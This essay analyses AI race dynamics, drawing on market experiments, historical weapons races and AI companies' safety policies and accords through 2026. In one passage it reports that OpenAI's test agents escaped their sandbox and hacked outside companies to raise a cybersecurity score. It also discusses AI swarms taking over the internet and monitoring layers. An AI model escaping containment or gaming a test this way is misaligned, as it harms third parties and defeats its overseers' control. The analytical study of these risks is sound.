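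Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets with two, three, four and five sellers under the same conditions. Two sellers sometimes colluded by limiting output. Three tended to produce as much as theory predicts when each seller acts in its own interest. Markets with four or five sellers were never collusive and often produced more than that.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites an experiment in which groups of four sellers showed more restraint than groups of six, and groups of two showed more still. It also cites one that found more collusion with two sellers than with three, though the difference was not significant among participants who were managers.

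More time doesn't seem to help larger groups show restraint. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let sellers repeat the game for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly moved towards restraint, but no group of four colluded permanently.

Three companies' models lead on most measures, and forecasts of who will develop AGI first give an effective number of a little over four actors. If AI companies behaved like these sellers, that many would be unlikely to slow down through unspoken agreement. Mutual restraint is more likely if the race is really between two governments, each able to control the companies on its side.

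The comparison with AI companies is uncertain for two reasons. First, the number of competitors had its clearest effects in experiments where sellers could not talk to each other, whereas AI companies can negotiate openly, admit inspectors and ask governments to enforce a common rule. Second, a seller who is cheated can respond in the next round, but a company that slows down and loses the race to AGI may never get another chance. This second difference means the market games could make restraint look easier than it would be.

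### Role-playing the race

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game for present and future decision-makers, teams act as the leaders of states and AI companies. They can negotiate, and they choose what to develop and whether to cooperate as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

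Races between the teams repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. The interests of companies and their governments diverged, which a model with one decision-maker per country can't represent. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These patterns are useful for finding problems that a simple model leaves out. For example, a planner who has watched an agreement collapse in a game may think earlier about inspections. But the patterns don't measure how often such things would happen in reality. The game's rules reflect its designers' beliefs about how AI develops and what makes it dangerous, so if racing often ends badly in the game, that is partly a result of the rules. The evidence is also mostly the facilitators' own observations.

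The games also did not isolate the effect of having more contenders. To do that, the organisers would have to run the same scenario many times, assign players at random to games with two companies or five, and decide in advance what counts as a broken agreement or an unsafe release.

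## Evidence from earlier technology and science races

Real races have put careers, wars or national survival at stake, which no laboratory game can reproduce. Their records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the rivals at random, but they give some evidence on whether fear of a rival makes people less careful and how well people judge who their rivals are. Scientists racing to publish do hastier and somewhat worse work. Governments racing for weapons have often overestimated how strong or numerous their rivals were.

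### Races to map a protein

To find the three-dimensional shape of a protein, biologists grow crystals of it, X-ray them and fit a model to the data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, but the second team still gets some. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations.

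Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this competition makes the work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. Their main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They combined three of the archive's scores into a quality index, which measures how carefully a team did the work, not how interesting the protein was.

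They also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations they would expect based on what scientists knew in advance, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They counted a race whenever a second team had submitted a near-identical structure before the first team's became public. A protein at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 percent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 percent for one at the 10th percentile.

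Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years. These structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the drop from the middle of a ranking to the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to map. Controlling for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to fill gaps in the archive and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the whole gap, these groups' quality would fall as steeply as other teams' as a protein's potential rises. It fell less steeply, and the difference implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential work by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this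 estimate cautious because the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

One result fits this account less well. Teams in recorded races finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the fear of a rival, while the archive records only actual rivals. This is plausible, since a team that rushes to beat a rival does the same hasty work whether or not the rival exists. The evidence that competition lowers quality therefore depends on indirect measures of competition.

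A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project where the chance that another team was doing the same work was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Those given the higher chance planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. The effects were mostly in the same direction among thousands of researchers in other fields. However, scientists may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

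Competition therefore seems to reduce care even when second place is worth a good deal. But Hill and Stein mainly compare a likely rival with an unlikely one, so their results can't show what happens when a field grows from three contenders to six. The damage was also mostly repairable, whereas a developer that lost control of an AGI might not get a second attempt. Later teams produced better structures that closed about three quarters of the quality gap, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

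### More entrants and less effort

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, directly studied the number of rivals. They analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve a set of problems. The organisers split the entrants into groups that worked on the same problems but competed separately. Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members. Their size varied mostly because entrants didn't divide evenly or failed to show up, which made the contests similar to an experiment.

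Each additional entrant lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, so five more entrants would lower it by about 8 percent. The best score in the group hardly changed. Boudreau and colleagues explain that people try less hard when they are less likely to win, but that each new entrant also adds a chance of an exceptional solution.

Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. Each extra entrant lowered the best score by 5.5 points when the problem belonged to one field and had a standard method, but raised it by about two points when the problem combined several fields, so nobody knew the best approach. The reported standard errors suggest that the rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant.

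AGI resembles the second kind if it still requires new ideas. An extra developer could then bring AGI sooner by raising the chance that someone finds the missing breakthrough. The same reasoning supports having many groups work on hard safety problems, as long as they try different methods and everyone adopts the best one.

However, the contest organisers could ignore bad entries. With a dangerous technology, the worst attempt matters as well as the best, and having more competitors also makes an exceptionally bad attempt more likely.

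### The German bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many on the Allied side thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 if they knew what the Americans knew. He was reasoning from the ability of Germany's scientists and their early start, without any intelligence reports from Germany.

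At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war. They kept only a modest research programme, while the Americans moved from research to production.

The Allies corrected their estimate slowly. In August 1943 the committee overseeing America's Manhattan Project still thought Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on, according to Makhijani. By the end of that year British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the necessary factories. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any doubt remained.

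By June 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, American investigators who had followed the army into Europe concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in December 1944 because the German threat had gone, but he seems to have been the only scientist who did, and the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly or feared for their careers, and most were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the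 Soviets.

These are one man's memories, written down 40 years later, but the project clearly did continue. A programme that starts because of a rival can take on enough other purposes to continue after the rival is gone. Groves's reply to the British also shows why a slowdown may need positive proof that a competitor has stopped, since failing to find the competitor's programme will not reassure anyone who fears the worst.

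The Germans, who had dropped out of the race while the Americans were still competing against them, made the opposite mistake. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how captured German scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. The Allies secretly recorded their conversations, and *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013) concludes from these recordings that the scientists had no specific intelligence about the American programme.

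The Western Allies also underestimated the Soviet Union, their wartime ally. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Three weeks after that test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, recounts that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact, although a year later they still had not identified any operational launch sites.

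The analysts did know about the missile tests. There were fewer than they had expected, so they concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. But because the tests continued, they assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. They based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The table compares the American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecast with the actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers.

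| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

According to Parkinson and Potter, the analysts' main error was not knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these missiles. The missile was cumbersome, and they preferred to wait for a better one. Estimates of AI developers' chips have a similar weakness, because they show what a developer could train, not what it has decided to train.

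The forecasts also tended to match the interests of the people who made them. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compares the previous year's forecasts of Soviet launchers for mid-1961, which were 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force ran America's ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet force. AI companies that want government support or tighter export controls have a similar interest in a strong Chinese rival.

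In April 1960 an interagency group correctly concluded that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site. The agencies then set up a permanent group to keep looking, and accepted a much lower launcher count only after satellites had photographed far more of the country. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September 1961 estimate, which made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

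The new figure was still too high, but the forecast in the same estimate, 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, included the true number, 91. The Air Force predicted about 250. Better evidence about sites under construction had improved both the count and the forecast.

The correction did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, its main type of ICBM. In a speech that year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that mistaken estimates contributed to the crisis but did not create it, because Soviet successes in missiles and spaceflight had alarmed analysts, politicians and the public.

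### The nuclear states that never appeared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six nuclear powers, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

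Forecasts of this kind relied heavily on which countries had enough industry and scientific skill to build a bomb, but many of those countries chose not to build one. Sweden, for example, studied a bomb for years before giving up the idea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Kennedy was also using his figures to warn what would happen if arms control failed. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial one that August. The forecast may have been wrong partly because governments acted on warnings like it.

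Scarce materials also limited the number of nuclear states. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country needs large, expensive plants to produce either. In the 1970s, the main suppliers agreed to restrict exports of equipment for these plants. Advanced AI chips are the closest counterpart, since few companies can make them and American controls already limit China's supply. But manufacturers sell these chips by the million for ordinary business uses. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number needed for a given level of capability, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed much less.

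Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. Nearly every country joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea withdrew. AI has no equivalent treaty, and a similar bargain would be harder to design. A treaty can allow nuclear power stations and forbid bombs because they are different products, but an AGI dangerous enough to forbid would probably also be the most commercially valuable.

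American security guarantees gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret nuclear weapons programmes. An allied government might similarly accept guaranteed access to American AI systems instead of paying for its own project. China would be unlikely to accept such a promise, and a rival company wants profits more than protection. The nearest equivalent for companies is a share of the winner's gains, as in the proposed windfall clause.

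Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and many governments later agreed to give inspectors broader access. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, but a satellite picture can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to computing records or to the chips themselves.

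### Where the comparisons fail

Governments ran the bomb and missile programmes, whereas companies lead in AI. A government can cancel a weapon it no longer needs, but a company whose closest rival dropped out would still have investors and customers who wanted a better model. It might therefore slow down even less than the Manhattan Project did. Rivals can test the products that companies sell, so an error as large as the missile gap is unlikely for released models but still possible for unreleased ones.

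AI is also much easier to copy. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945 but needed four more years to build a bomb, largely because it had to create an industry to produce plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. The small number of nuclear states after 80 years is therefore weak evidence that few actors would possess AGI once someone had built it. It also doesn't help much in predicting who will be first, because the forecasts of the 1960s were about how many countries would eventually have the bomb.

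Finally, each government in the nuclear arms race mainly feared its rivals' weapons, while an AI developer also has reason to fear its own system. A bomb has no goals and cannot copy itself to another country, but an AGI might escape its builder's control, so even a developer with no rivals could cause a disaster. This danger also gives developers a reason for caution that the protein scientists lacked, since a poor structure did the scientists little harm. But it can make developers more careful only if they believe their own system might escape.

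## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Leaders of the main AI companies say they fear their own systems, and several have published rules for handling the danger. Parts of those rules now depend on what rivals do, as one would expect from models of an AI race. But OpenAI and Anthropic also held back AI models in 2026, and in September several rival chief executives publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

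### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and a Critical one opens a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

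Under its policy on "marginal risk", OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

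If two companies both followed this rule, neither should relax its safeguards first, because each could do so only after the other had gone ahead with weaker ones. The decline would have to start with a third developer that had no such rule, so a careless newcomer could lead both companies to relax safeguards they would otherwise have kept.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each company applies it separately. Suppose a careless developer has already created a 5 percent chance of severe harm, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could call its own addition small, but five companies together would add 2.5 points.

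Competitors also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

There is less evidence that OpenAI has cut its testing short. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its preparedness chief, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". The reports and Heidecke could both be right. Software can do in hours what takes people weeks, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality.

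Anthropic changed its rules more drastically. In 2023 it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that contains no such promise.

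Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

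Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. The table summarises these commitments, and its last row adds the case they don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
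| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer |

In the race models, a close race with a careless rival is one of the most dangerous situations, and adding contenders makes it more likely. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to show strong safety measures, the chance that every rival could do so would be 64 percent with two rivals and 33 percent with five. Clear leads also become rarer as the number of contenders grows.

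The commitments in the first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may be close to a doubling. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's capability scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though the policy defines a doubling somewhat differently. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not count as highly capable if it only kept overall progress from slowing.

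The policy also sets out how much Anthropic thinks one company can do alone. For each danger, it lists the company's own plans beside what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. For AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation by itself. For AI that helps well-funded teams develop new weapons of these kinds, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, but recommends that the industry be able to stop even well-resourced attackers.

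It is hard to tell how much competition contributed to the change, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done with fewer rivals. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. The old promise may have become harder to keep simply because the models were approaching that threshold. Anthropic's sales were also growing very fast, so a pause would have cost it more revenue than in 2023. Its stated reasons closely match the race models, but a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would also have an interest in blaming its competitors.

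### Models that companies held back

On 2 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to its policy clarifying that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. That month it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

Anthropic lost little through this restraint. It gave up about two months of wider sales before releasing the similar Claude Fable 5, but its own researchers could presumably use Mythos throughout. Withholding a finished model slows a developer down only if the lost revenue leaves it with fewer chips, and may even help it by keeping rivals from copying the model.

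Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited Mythos as a reason for rules that would bind everyone. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

Some delays in 2026 were involuntary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Counting every delay as restraint would therefore make the companies look more cautious than they were.

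OpenAI went further than Anthropic in one respect by interrupting training as well as releases. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

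In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the break-in as the two developments that made better safeguards more urgent. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

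Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20 percent more compute. If that applied to everything OpenAI does, and its compute kept growing about threefold a year, the monitoring would set it back by two months of growth. The leading American companies are often less than two months apart, so this delay could be enough for OpenAI to lose its lead.

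On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. The Preparedness Framework had partly worked as intended, since a Critical rating required more protection and OpenAI added it. But OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework as its models approached the thresholds. The company says the changes tighten the framework, and the new text will show whether the exception for rivals remains.

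Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, Google and Anthropic had both overtaken its best public model.

This is the best example of a company putting safety ahead of speed, because OpenAI had close rivals and the delay probably put it at some disadvantage. The 2013 race model would predict very little caution in such a close contest. One possible explanation is that a month's delay matters less to the final outcome than that model assumes. Another is that the break-in had made OpenAI more afraid of its own systems, or of lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to delay, since an AI model that ignores the limits its users set would be a poor product.

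The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This is stronger evidence of corner-cutting than the reports of shorter tests, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

### From the staff letter to Amodei's essay

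A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

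The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause. He thought the companies wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

Some insiders became more pessimistic over the summer. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the United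 States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A common rule for American companies could end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic that Coxon described without ending the race between the United States and China that Bessent described.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

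Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023, when others proposed it, would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he meant it, would let companies keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

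His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

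Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He later added that the companies could start without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

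The companies agreed fastest to accept evaluators, the step that required the least sacrifice. Evaluators might embarrass a company or slow a release, but they don't by themselves reduce its chance of being first. A limit on speed would reduce that chance, and no company offered one. In the market experiments, groups of four or five sellers who could not talk to each other failed to show restraint. AI companies can talk to each other, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

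Critics saw self-interest in the proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large companies' request to bend the competition rules "a cartel by any other name". A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high, and an agreed speed limit would have a similar form. Whether it harmed the public would depend largely on whether the danger was real and whether smaller companies could still enter the market. Using outside evaluators alone raises this concern much less, because they don't restrict what a company can build or sell.

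President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, asked why Amodei needed the government's help at all. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he argued that companies worried about superintelligence could simply choose not to develop it. In race models, a company that stops alone gives up the prize and still faces the danger from its rivals. This answers Sacks only in part, because Anthropic could have offered to slow down somewhat on its own as a sign of good faith.

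In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader has more to gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind Anthropic by Karpf's account, also supported the proposal. Musk may have had another reason to support it, because Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him.

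Governments were less receptive. The commentator Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observes that the companies also kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, though releasing a smaller, cheaper model is consistent with calling for a slowdown at the frontier. Frontier models also kept improving. By mid-November the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index was eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place in September. The companies may have done much of the training for these newer models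 before Amodei's essay, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, but two months of public agreement had not yet produced a visible slowdown.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first five are the developers with the most compute, so the Accord covers nearly every American company with a realistic chance of developing AGI first.

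The one-page document calls for four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A board committee oversees all of this and receives the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

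Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Accord mentions that its measures could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply even if one hired a strict evaluator and the other a lenient one. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, which is why Gan concluded that it would not slow a race.

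Basu reports that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The Accord's value may lie mainly in the audits, because outside evaluators would already have access to check compliance if the companies later agreed on a maximum speed of development. Until then, an audit can find a careless practice, but the company still decides whether a delay is worth falling behind its competitors.

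Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists attendees who did not sign the accord, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Their companies own enough chips to equip a frontier laboratory, so they could enter the race without having made its promises.

No Chinese developer signed either. In the short run, this limits the Accord less than Bessent's argument suggests, because the best Chinese models were five to nine months behind in early 2026. If the American companies slowed down only slightly, most would probably stay ahead. A long slowdown would be riskier for them, especially if they kept publishing models that Chinese developers could copy.

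### Careful and careless newcomers

Another contender's effect on safety depends on how it behaves, and the current contenders behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed rules and agreed to admit outside evaluators. Hassabis wants a standards body that would design tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories. Microsoft has announced a code of conduct for its own models, and Nadella supports independent auditors, though he insists that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Musk's reply to Amodei included no policy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the Accord and called it a starting point for industry standards.

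These are mostly statements of intent, so they give only a rough idea of how safe each company is. Reported accidents are not much better, because they depend on companies looking for incidents and publishing them. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. A company that never looked for such incidents, or never published them, would have a cleaner record than either. Embedded evaluators could make comparisons fairer, but only between companies that give them access.

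A careless newcomer could also weaken the leaders' safety rules without coming close to developing AGI first. OpenAI's exception for rivals depends on whether another system has reached a fixed level of danger, so a developer many months behind could trigger it by reaching that level later. An open-weight model is especially likely to do so, because anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards. If Chinese models are about as far behind in hacking as they are in general, one could match GPT-6 Astra's Critical abilities between February and June 2027. If its developer then published the weights, OpenAI would have to decide whether to keep its own safeguards as strict.

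## The arguments for one project, a few or many

One reason to want fewer developers is that a careless newcomer can lead more responsible ones to relax their safeguards. Another is that each developer could make a fatal mistake of its own. People who want more developers worry that whoever controls the only AGI would have too much power for anyone to restrain. Much of the disagreement depends on whether different developers would make the same mistakes, and on whether one good AI system could protect people from a bad one.

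### Less racing and fewer targets

If all Western developers merged, they would stop racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, expects this benefit to be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivalry also has some benefits, since it leads companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

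The effect of a single project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to slow down later. But bureaucracy might slow the project's progress, and China might respond by pooling its own chips or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find it hard to justify a pause.

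Fewer developers means fewer places to steal from. If a thief has an independent 20 percent chance of success against each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft is 49 percent. A single project would have more money for security and probably more help from the government, but it would also attract stronger and earlier attacks. If those attacks succeeded half the time, the merger would not have reduced the risk of theft. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weak thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and motive to try harder. The US government could instead require strong security at several companies, which would remove much of the reason to merge them.

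### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose several developers can each deploy an AGI, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a fatal system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This is 5 percent for one developer, 14 percent for three and 40 percent for ten.

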